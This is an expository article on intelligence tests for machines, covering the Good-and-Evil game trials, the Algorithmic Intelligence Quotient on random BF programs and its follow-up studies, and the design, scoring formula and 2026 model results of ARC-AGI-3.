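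In *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011) tested Q-learning, a standard learning program, in these worlds. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates of the rewards to come, one for each combination of situation and action. In this version, each step moved the relevant estimate 5 percent of the way towards a target, which was the reward just received plus 0.35 times the highest estimate for the new situation.

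A situation was the arrangement of Good, Evil and the agent in the cells. Good and Evil couldn't share a cell, so there were 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 situations in a world of three cells and 9 × 9 × 8 = 648 in a world of nine.

For comparison, the researchers used a random agent, a "follower" that moves to Good's present cell if it can, and an "oracle" that knows Good's next cell in advance. After 10,000 steps in one world of eight cells, the results were roughly as follows:

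| Agent | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Random | 0 |
| Follower | 0.5 |
| Q-learning | 0.625 |
| Oracle | 0.83 |

Q-learning also overtook the follower on average over 100 three-cell worlds and 100 nine-cell worlds, but it learned slowly, especially in the larger worlds.

The researchers estimated a world's complexity with gzip, a common file-compression program. They wrote out the map and the list of actions as text, compressed the text, and multiplied its compressed length by the number of actions. For the world in the table, 119 characters shrank to 60, and there were nine actions, which gives 540. Q-learning's rewards fell clearly as this number rose. The other three agents' rewards hardly changed, as expected of agents that don't learn. The estimate therefore captured something that makes these worlds hard for a learner.

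### The trial on people

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) then gave the prototype to 20 people from a university department, aged 20 to 50. Each person played seven worlds, one of each size from three to nine cells. The smallest world lasted 20 steps and each additional cell added ten, for a total of 350 steps, or about 23 minutes at four seconds per step. Q-learning played the same 140 worlds separately.

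People saw the cells as colored squares and the figures as neutral symbols, since a symbol such as a skull and crossbones would have identified Evil. An arrow pointing up or down showed each reward. The instructions, which Insa Cabrera (2011) reproduces in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, explained which symbol was theirs and that they should collect as many positive rewards as possible. Nobody told them about Good and Evil. The screen did not show a running total, because a bad score might discourage some people and motivate others.

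| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between reward and complexity | −0.257 | −0.444 |
| World sizes with a significant correlation | 2 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

Q-learning's small lead was not statistically significant, and the number of cells had no significant effect on the rewards of people or Q-learning. Complexity did have a significant effect, but it explained only about 7 percent of the variation in people's rewards and 20 percent of the variation in Q-learning's. This time the researchers estimated complexity by compressing only the list of actions, an estimate Insa Cabrera calls clearly crude. The lists averaged between three and nine actions, which is too short to compress much, so the estimate probably measured mainly the length of the list.

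### Why people did no better

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wondered whether the sample was too small. The statistics they report imply that the standard error of the difference was about 0.032. The 95 percent interval runs from a lead of 0.09 for Q-learning to a lead of 0.05 for people. A larger sample under the same conditions might have shown that people were slightly better, but probably not that they were much better. Longer games might have helped Q-learning more than people, because it needs many steps to learn.

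The conditions favored Q-learning. The researchers had chosen its learning rate of 0.05 and discount factor of 0.35 from 400 combinations, each tested in 1,000 sessions on worlds of this type, while the people had no preparation. The discount factor also suggests that these worlds need little planning, because an agent with that setting looks only about one and a half steps ahead.

People also had to find out what the game was about. In a questionnaire afterwards, most told Insa Cabrera that they had clicked mostly at random until about halfway through, when they understood how it worked. Many had looked for a meaning in the colors of the cells, which meant nothing. This was a reasonable guess, since colors usually mean something in designed games. Q-learning couldn't make this mistake, because its input described only which figure was in which cell. The researchers had therefore already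 solved part of the test for the program, although in theory it took the same test as the people.

By the time people understood the rules, the lists of actions had grown longer, and people found them very hard to memorize because a random list has no theme to help them remember it. Each world also had a new map and a new list, so people could carry over only their understanding of the rules. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues think people would do better if they could build on earlier worlds. They think the main fault is how the test generates its worlds, since random draws that favor simplicity almost never produce a world where knowledge from earlier worlds or contact with others would be useful.

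Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that people and machines can take the same test with only the interface changed, but that this test doesn't place them correctly on one scale. They based the second conclusion on their view that Q-learning isn't very intelligent. Insa-Cabrera puts this more strongly, assuming without any test that people are far superior.

This reasoning uses a prior opinion to judge the test. Legg and Hutter had no such expectation for Υ and wondered whether some learning programs might score as well as people. The trial can't settle that question because all 140 worlds were variations on one small game, so its average doesn't cover a wide range of worlds. That narrow range is a better reason to distrust the comparison than people's failure to win.

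The trial also didn't examine the adaptive algorithm. The seven sizes were fixed in advance, speed didn't count, and Good and Evil repeated their lists instead of running arbitrary programs. The anytime test might still rank people and Q-learning differently.

### Other agents in the world

Good and Evil never responded to the player, so the worlds involved no real social interaction. Insa Cabrera had already placed the random agent, the follower, the oracle and Q-learning in the same world. Agents that met in a cell each received the full reward, so they didn't compete. The follower and the oracle did as well as before, but Q-learning did worse. Its table now needed a separate entry for every arrangement of the agents, although the others' positions made no difference to its rewards.

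Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, made the agents compete by dividing each reward among those in the same cell. They added SARSA and QV-learning, two relatives of Q-learning, and used 100 worlds of nine cells. Good and Evil now avoided occupied cells. The table below compares Q-learning's results with the largest possible number of ways to place the agents in the cells, which is 9 × 8 for Good and Evil, multiplied by 9 for each additional agent.

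| Agents besides Good and Evil | Arrangements | Steps | Q-learning's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning alone | 648 | 10,000 | Approaching 0.5 |
| Three learning programs | 52,488 | 100,000 | Nearly 0.2 |
| The same three and a random agent | 472,392 | 10,000 | Below 0.02 |
| All six agents | 38 million | 10,000 | About as bad as random play |

Part of the fall is due to sharing, since three equally good competitors could average at most 1/3 each. But the learning programs also did badly when their only competitor was a random agent, which is a weak rival. The researchers blame the size of the table, and the numbers support this explanation because a program can visit only a tiny fraction of 38 million arrangements in 10,000 steps.

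In another experiment the agents cooperated, and each received the group's average reward. This made learning harder in a different way, because a program could no longer separate the effect of its own actions on the reward from the effect of the other agents' actions. When two Q-learning programs played as a team against two SARSA programs, neither team was clearly better, but within each team one program averaged about 0.13 and the other almost zero.

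Adding agents also unbalanced the worlds. The better agents took most of the positive rewards and left the negative ones, so a random agent now averaged slightly less than zero. The difficulty of a world also depended on which other agents were in it, so an examiner would first have to know their intelligence to measure that of any one agent.

Hernández-Orallo and several colleagues had proposed a way to avoid this circularity, which they named the Darwin-Wallace distribution after the two discoverers of natural selection. The first generation of agents consists of random programs, with more weight on simple ones. They interact in random worlds, and agents with poor rewards are more likely to die and be replaced. Each new generation interacts with agents from the previous one, so later generations should be harder to compete and cooperate with. The procedure doesn't require anyone to rate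 the agents in advance, but it would take an enormous amount of computation.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues found their results somewhat encouraging, because even very simple companions made the worlds much harder. They guessed that people would still cope in such worlds while the learning programs' performance would fall sharply, which would show the expected difference between them. They had not yet tested this with people.

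Even if the guess is right, the difference might have little to do with social intelligence. The follower coped well with company by ignoring everyone except Good and Evil. Q-learning failed because its table distinguished situations by every bystander's position. A program could avoid this by learning to ignore bystanders, without understanding other agents. The researchers suggest trying programs that estimate values from general features of a situation instead of storing each arrangement separately.

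In a later OECD chapter, *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo describes AI systems by 14 abilities, which a system may have independently of one another.

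## The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient: scoring agents on random programs

Shane Legg and Joel Veness designed a test that is closer to Υ than the game of Good and Evil is, because its worlds can be any program in a universal language. They describe it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and call its score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They wanted a name that people would recognize, although the score, like a modern IQ, isn't a quotient.

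### Drawing worlds bit by bit

Υ multiplies an agent's value in each world by 2^−K, which no program can compute. Legg and Veness avoid the multiplication by drawing programs at random. In effect, they toss a coin for each bit and stop as soon as the bits form a complete program, which is always clear in a prefix-free language. A particular three-bit program comes up with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, and one of l bits with probability 2^−l. Each program therefore appears in the sample roughly in proportion to its weight, so the score is a plain average of the results.

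In the earlier example, worlds A, B and C had the programs 0, 10 and 110. In 800 draws, A would come up about 400 times, B 200 times, C 100 times and other worlds 100 times. If the generalist earned nothing in the other worlds, its average would be (400 × 0.6 + 200 × 0.4 + 100 × 0.2) / 800 = 0.425, the same as the weighted sum.

This method counts every program for a world, while Υ counts only the shortest. A world with one program of 10 bits and four of 12 bits gets a weight of 2^−10 + 4 × 2^−12 = 2^−9, twice its weight in Υ. Because all programs count, the examiner never has to calculate a complexity. According to Legg and Veness, the C-test needed more than two trillion program runs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program. But the examiner knows the length of only one program for each world, and that program may be much longer than the shortest.

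### Worlds written in BF

The reference machine runs BF, a tiny programming language by Urban Müller. Legg and Veness chose it because random symbols easily form valid programs. A BF program works on a tape, a row of cells that each hold a number, and a pointer marks the current cell. In the standard setting, the numbers run from 0 to 4, and increasing a 4 by 1 gives 0.

| Symbol | Effect |
|---|---|
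| `>` and `<` | Move the pointer one cell to the right or left |
| `+` and `-` | Add 1 to the current cell or subtract 1 from it |
| `,` | Copy the next number from the input into the cell |
| `.` | Write the cell's number to the output |
| `[` and `]` | Repeat the part in between as long as the current cell isn't zero |
| `%` | Put a random number in the cell |
| `#` | End the program |

The first eight symbols are standard BF. Legg and Veness added the percent sign so that worlds could involve chance.

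At each step, the program's input contains the agent's latest and earlier actions. The program runs, and the first number it writes becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, while the second becomes the observation. If the program tries to write a third number, its turn ends.

In a practical test, programs that run forever are no worse than very slow ones, so Legg and Veness discard any program that takes more than 1,000 computation steps in one turn. About 90 percent of programs stay within this limit. In 2005 Dobrev had kept machines that ran too long in the test and recorded a draw.

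Legg and Veness also discard programs that can't read the agent's actions or can't write any output. They shorten the rest by deleting code that obviously does nothing, such as a plus followed by a minus.

Finally, the first bit of each program determines whether the signs of all its rewards are reversed. This gives random play an expected score of zero, the baseline that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had suggested. The anytime test required each world to be balanced by itself, but here each world only needs a counterpart with reversed rewards, as on the symmetric machines that Alexander and Hutter later proposed.

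### A program traced by hand

Consider the program `,+.,.#` and suppose that the agent's latest action was 3 and the one before it was 1. If the input lists the latest action first, the program runs as follows:

| Symbol | What happens | Cell | Output so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| `,` | Reads the latest action | 3 | none |
| `+` | Adds 1 | 4 | none |
| `.` | Writes the reward | 4 | 4 |
| `,` | Reads the previous action | 1 | 4 |
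| `.` | Writes the observation | 1 | 4, 1 |
| `#` | Ends | 1 | 4, 1 |

If the five numbers stand for evenly spaced rewards, a 4 means +100. Actions 0 to 4 then earn −50, 0, 50, 100 and −100. The last is −100 because adding 1 to 4 wraps around to 0. The agent has to discover that action 3 is best, or action 4 if the signs are reversed. The observation only repeats the agent's previous action, so the agent can ignore it.

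If all ten symbols are equally likely, this program comes up about once in a million draws. Nothing after the second full stop can change the output, so every program that begins with `,+.,.` produces the same world, unless it later loops for too long. Together, these programs come up about once in 100,000 draws, which gives the world about ten times the weight of its shortest program.

Another short program, `[-]-.,.#`, reduces the cell to zero and then subtracts 1, which gives 4. The reward is +100 at every step, whatever the agent does. With the signs reversed, the reward is always −100. Every agent averages zero over the two versions, so running them takes time but doesn't help distinguish between agents.

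### Runs of a fixed length

An examiner can't tell whether a random program will keep total reward within Υ's cap. Legg and Veness considered geometric discounting instead, which would let the examiner stop a run once the remaining rewards were too small to matter. They rejected it because it gives the least weight to the late steps, when the agent has learned the most. In AIQ, every run has a fixed number of steps and all rewards count equally.

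This is close to what Dobrev did in 2005, when he fixed a life at 100 games and scored the average result. It also makes the score depend on run length, a parameter Legg and Hutter had avoided, because an agent may do well in long runs and badly in short ones. The longest runs in the published tests have 100,000 steps. At the four seconds per step that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues allowed people, one such run would take a person 111 hours.

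### Fewer runs for the same precision

Scoring an agent on 10,000 programs for 100,000 steps each takes a billion steps. Running the programs on several processors at once can make the test ten times faster. Legg and Veness also used three statistical methods to get the same precision from fewer runs.

One is stratified sampling, which divides the programs into groups and samples each group separately. Suppose that 90 percent of programs belong to a group where results have a standard deviation of 10, and the other 10 percent to a group where it is 90. The runs are best divided in proportion to each group's share of programs times its standard deviation. Both products are 9 here, so each group should get half of the runs. The examiner then averages the results within each group and combines the two averages with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If both groups have the same true average, 1,000 runs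 divided this way are as precise as about 2,800 ordinary ones.

In AIQ, the groups depend on a program's length and on whether it contains certain patterns of symbols. Nobody knows each group's standard deviation in advance, so the test estimates it from the results so far and keeps adjusting how many samples each group gets. This made the test about four times as efficient.

The second method runs each program twice, with the sign bit off and then on. For the random agent, a high score in one run tends to offset a low score in the other, so the average is very precise. A good learner may do well in both runs, so less of the variation cancels. For most agents, the method improved efficiency by less than a factor of 1.5.

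The third method is to compare two agents on the same programs, so that neither gets an easier sample. In Dobrev's test, too, the examiner selects the problems at random but gives all candidates the same ones. Suppose each agent's results have a standard deviation of 40 and the correlation between the two agents' results is 0.9. With 1,000 programs, the standard error of the difference between their average scores is 1.8 for separate samples and 0.6 for a shared one.

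### What the first agents scored

Legg and Veness compared six agents:

- Random chooses every action at random.
- Freq records the average reward for each action and ignores observations. It usually takes the best action and sometimes tries a random one.
- Q(0) is basic Q-learning, the method from the trial with Good and Evil.
- Q(λ) also credits earlier actions with a reward, instead of only the latest.
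- HLQ(λ) is similar but adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI is an approximation of AIXI. Its predictions depend on a limited stretch of recent history, and it plans by simulating a limited number of possible futures at random.

Legg and Veness tested each agent on 10,000 programs, except MC-AIXI, which they tested on fewer because it needs much more computation. They searched for the best settings for each agent. In runs of 100,000 steps, the agents' scores from lowest to highest were Random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI, as they had expected.

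Part of the ranking was almost guaranteed. Q(0) is Q(λ) with λ set to zero, so if the search for the best settings included zero, Q(λ) could fall behind Q(0) only by chance. The position of MC-AIXI is more informative, since it works differently from the others. All agents scored lower in shorter runs, but MC-AIXI lost its lead and fell behind some of the simpler ones, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn. Legg and Veness tried to modify it to do equally well in short runs, but did not succeed.

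They also varied MC-AIXI's planning and memory in runs of 50,000 steps. Simulating more futures consistently raised its score. A longer memory helped only up to a depth of about 8, although the margins of error were too wide to be sure of this. Even longer memories might help in longer runs.

Legg and Veness got similar results when they changed the number of symbols on the tape to 2, 10 or 20, although all agents learned more slowly with more symbols. Swapping the reward and the observation in the output made no qualitative difference. A higher limit on computation per turn had no measurable effect.

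### How long the programs are

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had warned that random draws would produce little except trivial worlds. To check this, Legg and Veness generated 200,000 valid programs. Almost 40 percent had ten symbols or fewer, but a large share had 20 or more.

The ten-symbol alphabet helps to explain this. Each additional symbol divides the probability of a particular program by ten but multiplies the number of possible programs by nine, so the total probability falls by only a tenth from one length to the next. The requirement that a program both read and write removes mostly short programs. Ignoring the other rules, about 30 percent of the remaining programs have ten symbols or fewer before the end marker, and a third have 20 or more. Deleting useless code shortens some programs, which brings the 30 percent closer to the measured figure.

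Stratified sampling shifted testing further towards long programs. In a test of HLQ(λ), only 20 percent of the runs used programs of ten symbols or fewer. The shift doesn't change the expected score, because each group of programs keeps its original weight in the average.

Legg and Veness looked at some of the programs and found those with fewer than five symbols uninteresting. Many of those with 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible. But a program that is hard for a person to read may still be easy for an agent. If we added 25 symbols after the second full stop in the program traced above, the agent would still only have to find the best of five actions.

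### Repeating the test

Ondřej Vadinský (2016), in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, repeated the experiments with new samples of programs. The table gives the new scores minus the original ones, with confidence intervals:

| Agent | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| Q(0) | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
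| Q(λ) | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.7 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| MC-AIXI | 3.5 ± 1.8 | −0.1 ± 1.9 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

The agents' ranking by best score stayed the same. In the longest runs, the four simpler learning agents each scored about one point lower, possibly because the new test programs were slightly harder. MC-AIXI's results differed more, but Legg and Veness had not published its exact settings.

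Vadinský therefore tried 840 settings of MC-AIXI. In runs of 100,000 steps, settings that planned only one step ahead averaged 39.8, and those that planned two to five steps ahead averaged 49.5. Within the second group, settings that experimented less and less often over time averaged 51.9 with a memory depth of 8 and 50.0 with depths of 16 and 32. This agrees with the earlier finding that memory beyond a depth of 8 doesn't help.

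The weakest group of settings averaged 26.8. Vadinský concluded that a single agent's settings made a pronounced difference, while the overall results of different agents were closer together. An AIQ score therefore measures a method together with its settings, and a fair comparison requires a long search for good settings for every agent.

Contrary to one finding of the original study, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018) reports that the number of available actions seems to matter. When the tape had 20 symbols instead of 5, the agents' order changed. Every agent's score fell except Freq's, and MC-AIXI's fell especially far. The reason may be that Vadinský had chosen the agents' settings for five symbols. But the number of symbols is part of the reference machine, so even a change of machine far less extreme than switching to Hibbard's chess machine can reorder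 real agents with fixed settings.

### Programs that test nothing

Vadinský's doctoral thesis, *An Analysis of the Presumptions of Intelligent Behaviour of Computer Systems* (2018), found that about 17 percent of the programs return random rewards. No agent can do better than another in these worlds except by luck. They also limit the score, because an agent that earned +100 at every step of every other world would average only about 83.

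At least 74 percent of the programs contained useless code that the original filter had missed. In `[+.>]-,,#`, a program from Vadinský's talk, the minus sign has no effect because the comma after it replaces the number in the cell.

Vadinský's improved filter removed more useless code and greatly reduced the share of programs with random rewards. He also added an optional minimum length for programs, as Hibbard had proposed, which makes the test harder and its results less dependent on the reference machine. Saving intermediate results cut the running time by 30 percent, and stopping once an agent's rewards have settled reduced it further, by more than 40 percent.

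The thesis also proposes measuring how quickly an agent's score settles and how long the agent takes to respond. These measures can distinguish agents with nearly equal scores. Response time also covers speed of thought, which Υ and AIQ both leave out.

### Neural networks in the test

The original agents don't use neural networks. *Assessing Policy Optimization agents using Algorithmic IQ test* (Zeman, 2023) added two that do, Vanilla Policy Gradient (VPG) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Both use a network to choose actions and adjust it after each batch of steps to make actions with good results more likely. PPO limits how much each adjustment can change the agent's behavior.

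Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, compared VPG and PPO with Q-learning. With enough training, all three reached similar maximum scores, but in short runs the differences were large. VPG and PPO started lower than Q-learning, and PPO learned faster than VPG. The results also depended on the number of steps in a batch. According to the notes to the code, *Policy Optimisation Agents Module for the AIQ Test* (2023), numerical errors become more frequent as batches get smaller. With batches of ten steps, these errors noticeably reduced the scores, so a low score there partly reflects a fault in the software.

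Dvořák (2024), in *Vyhodnocení agentů hlubokého Q-učení pomocí testu algoritmického IQ*, tested two versions of deep Q-learning, which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network. Both ranked near the top among the agents tested, but neither was significantly better than plain Q-learning. This isn't surprising, because the standard setting has five observations and five actions, so a table that pairs each action with the latest observation has only 25 entries. A network is most useful when there are far too many situations for a table, as in the crowded worlds of Good and Evil.

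Marek (2025), in *Implementace agenta Dyna-Q do testu algoritmického IQ*, tested Dyna-Q, which adds planning with a learned model to Q-learning. Dyna-Q did better with fewer planning steps, whereas MC-AIXI had improved with more search. Dyna-Q's model may often have been wrong, so that extra planning reinforced its errors. Marek cautions that the evaluation was limited and the findings may be incorrect.

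### Weighting by difficulty

Hernández-Orallo proposed weighting worlds by the complexity of their solutions. Štipl (2026) applied this idea to AIQ in *Analýza obtížnosti prostředí v testu algoritmického IQ*. He searched for programs that solve each world and measured the world's difficulty by the Kt complexity of the solution. The study covered 14 agents and 5,715 worlds.

Worlds easier than the median determined 70 percent of the original AIQ score. Agents did worse in worlds that were more difficult by this measure, but the correlation was only −0.23, so difficulty explained about 5 percent of the variation in their results. The measure is therefore reasonable, but it misses most of what makes a world hard for these agents.

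Štipl also calculated a score called d-AIQ, which gives each of the 13 levels of difficulty the same weight. It differs significantly from AIQ. Štipl tried two reference machines for the solutions, and d-AIQ distinguished between agents significantly better than AIQ with only one of them. Measuring difficulty by solutions therefore doesn't remove the dependence on the reference machine.

### Random programs and language models

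Researchers have used AIQ mainly to test programs that learn from rewards, and apparently never to test a language model. They have also used random programs to train neural networks. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) describes networks that learned to predict the output of random programs on a universal machine. Larger networks did better, and large ones of the type used in language models could apply what they had learned to other prediction tasks. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) also generates training data with programs in a language like BF, with an end marker and a limit on running time. A model trained this way might do well on AIQ because it had practiced on very similar worlds.

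BF's simplicity also affects what AIQ measures. Legg and Veness point out that a machine resembling Lisp would give more weight to worlds built from lists, and one resembling Prolog would give more weight to worlds built from logical rules. Very simple machines give more weight to small abstract problems like those in some IQ tests. Legg and Veness thought a complex machine should resemble the real world, so that each challenge would be as common in the test as in reality. Such a machine would be much harder to build.

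Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, uses a trained language model as the reference machine for a new C-test. Programs are prompts in ordinary language. For example, "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" is a program for the series Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro. A prompt's length in bits depends on the probability the model assigns to each token, or piece of text. Three tokens with probabilities 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 have a total length of 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 bits. As in Kt, one then adds the logarithm of the running time, measured here as the number of tokens the model processes. If that number is 1,024, the total is 6 + 10 = 16 bits.

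The model calculates these probabilities after it has seen the beginning of the series. If it would continue the series correctly without a prompt, the program adds nothing to the measured complexity, and only the running time counts. By design, familiar human knowledge therefore adds little to the complexity, whereas the original C-test used a minimal machine with no built-in knowledge.

Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve language models. The rank correlation between an item's difficulty and the models' success was −0.79. A model with 14 billion parameters was large enough to serve as the reference machine. The models' scores also correlated at 0.76 with a general index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI. As in the 1998 trial on people, a formula predicted which series the examinees would find hard. But the items are still series, so the worlds remain passive.

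## ARC-AGI-3: an average over games designed by people

AIQ draws its worlds from random programs, and few of them resemble anything an agent would meet outside the test. Some researchers would rather weight worlds by how much they matter in practice. In 2010 Ben Goertzel defined "pragmatic general intelligence", which replaces the 2^−K in Υ, Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, with the probability that the agent will face each world. It also weights the goals the agent might have there. In the earlier example with three worlds, the weights for an agent that will spend most of its life in C might be 0.8 for C and 0.1 each for A and B. The specialist then scores 0.82 and the generalist 0.26.

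In 2011, Tom Schaul, Julian Togelius and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed measuring intelligence with games. They sketched a version of Υ for lives of limited length, in which the examiner draws games at random from a language designed to describe them. A short program in such a language can describe a maze with a pursuer, while the same game would take a very long program in BF.

The worlds in ARC-AGI-3 are small video games that designers invented one by one instead of drawing them at random. The ARC Prize Foundation, founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released the test in March 2026 to find out whether AI systems learn unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people do.

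### Making the games

The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out the design rules. A game may rely only on "core knowledge", which covers simple geometry, basic physics such as gravity, and the ideas that objects persist and can collide and that some things pursue goals. It contains no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

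Each game must also differ from the others. The designers treat two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50 percent shorter than the two separate solutions combined. Taken literally, this rule excludes almost nothing. A program that solves both games also solves each of them, so it can't be shorter than the shortest solution for either. If the shortest solutions have 400 and 500 lines, the joint program needs at least 500, but the rule flags the games only if it has 450 or fewer. In practice, programmers rarely write the shortest possible solution, so the rule may exclude more pairs.

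Programs also play each game at random. Random play should solve a level in no more than 1 of 10,000 attempts, although the foundation allows a higher rate in the tutorial. In the game ls20, random play solves the first level once in 355 attempts. Dobrev's 2019 filter did nearly the opposite. It kept only worlds where a random player had won, because Dobrev had no other evidence that anyone could win them.

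The foundation gets that evidence by having ten members of the public try each game, and it includes a game only if at least two of them complete every level. The test can therefore include worlds where winning takes skill, but it leaves out every world that people can't master.

People tried 414 candidate games, and 135 are now in the test. The foundation has published 25 of them. It uses another 55 to test commercial models, which carries a small risk of a leak, and keeps the last 55 for a competition with stricter secrecy. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently. Results on the public games don't count in the official ranking. To show why, the foundation released a program that scores 100 percent on them by replaying human moves, much like the memorizing program Dobrev warned about.

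### What the player sees

The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 possible colors, and sometimes a short animation. The possible actions are up to five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, and only actions are counted, so a model can reason or run calculations for any length of time before acting.

A model receives a list of the available actions and a short prompt that begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It isn't told the rules or what it has to do to win. People in the trials received the same information. Zeng, Wang and colleagues point out in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the games also give no intermediate rewards. The player has to work out the goal, usually without any confirmation until a level ends.

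### The scoring rule

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula for one level:

level score = (human baseline / agent's actions)², but at most 1.15

To set the baseline, the foundation takes the people who completed the level the first time they played the game and ranks them by number of actions. The baseline is the middle person's number of actions, or the higher number if two people share the middle. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 0.25, and one that needs ten times as many scores 0.01. An unfinished level scores 0.

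The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. Here is an invented result for a game with six levels:

| Level (weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
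| 6 | 60 | not completed | 0 | 0 |

On level 1 the formula gives (10/8)² = 1.56, which the limit reduces to 1.15. The last column adds up to 7.71 and the weights to 21, so the agent scores 36.7 percent. If it had completed level 6 in 60 actions, it would have scored 65.3 percent.

A game's score also can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight, which here is 15/21, or 71.4 percent. The total score is the plain average of all the game scores. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, so a completed level scores at least 4 percent.

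ARC Prize explains a score of 100 percent as matching the baseline on every level, but an agent can fall short on one level and still reach 100 percent, because the limit on a level's score is 1.15 rather than 1. An agent that scores 1.15 on each of the first five levels of this game needs only 0.625 on the last, so it can use 26 percent more actions there than the baseline.

### The test as a weighted average

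ARC-AGI-3 has all the elements of the earlier definitions:

| Element | In ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| History | All images and actions so far, or as much of them as the agent's software keeps |
| Reward | Completing a level, which is worth less the more actions it took |
| Length of life | One game, with a limited number of actions per level |
| Weights | Equal for all games in the set, zero for all other worlds |

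The reward for completing a level falls with the square of the number of actions. Legg and Hutter considered the same i² discount, but here the count restarts at each level. Ignoring the upper limit, ten wasted actions reduce the level's reward by 56 percent if the agent would otherwise have finished at step 20, but by only 17 percent if it would have finished at step 100.

In Υ the agent receives the rewards that make up its score, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 it sees only that it has completed a level. The ARC-AGI-3 prompt doesn't mention the number of actions, so an agent that experiments freely until it wins is following its instructions but still loses points for the extra actions.

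Players can recover from most mistakes, but the wasted actions still count. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that a player can restart the current level at any time, which counts as one action, but can't return to a completed level. ARC Prize reports in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that in at least one level, players had to make a blind choice that could prevent them from finishing in the fewest possible actions. At the time, the baseline was the second-best person's result, so one unlucky guess could lower a score a lot. The foundation switched to the median result and raised the maximum score for a level from 1 to 1.15, which reduces the effect of bad luck but doesn't eliminate it.

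ARC Prize considers the test beaten when a system is, on average, at least as efficient as people in games it hasn't seen before. This is close to Dobrev's first definition with Virgil's amendment, but ARC Prize's median is a stricter standard than Virgil's because it counts only people who completed the level.

### How people did

The technical report gives the number of participants as 486, while ARC Prize's article on the human data gives 458. They attended 90-minute sessions at a test center in San Francisco and earned a fee, plus five dollars for each game they solved. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

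ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 percent of the games, which is true of people as a group and guaranteed by how the games were selected. Individuals did much worse. ARC Prize lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, which are the easier ones, and 145 (42 percent) reached the end. All ten players completed r11l, but only 2 of 14 completed bp35 and 2 of 12 completed sp80. Since unfinished levels score zero, a typical person would score well below 100 percent. The baseline for the last level of sp80 was set by the slower of the two people who completed it.

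### How models did

When the test came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the 55 semi-private games, 0.5 percent. By July 2026, according to Zeng and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had raised the record to 7.78 percent. On September 3, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7 percent in one set-up and 99.9 percent in another. On November 18, TecStudio reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to reach 100 percent. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores released with the foundation's yearly results on December 4.

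| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard set-up | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | not given |

The set-ups differ in what the model remembers. In the standard one, the model carries forward the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had pointed out this difference in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). No leading model on the official ranking had got past the first level of the game cd82, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it kept its earlier reasoning.

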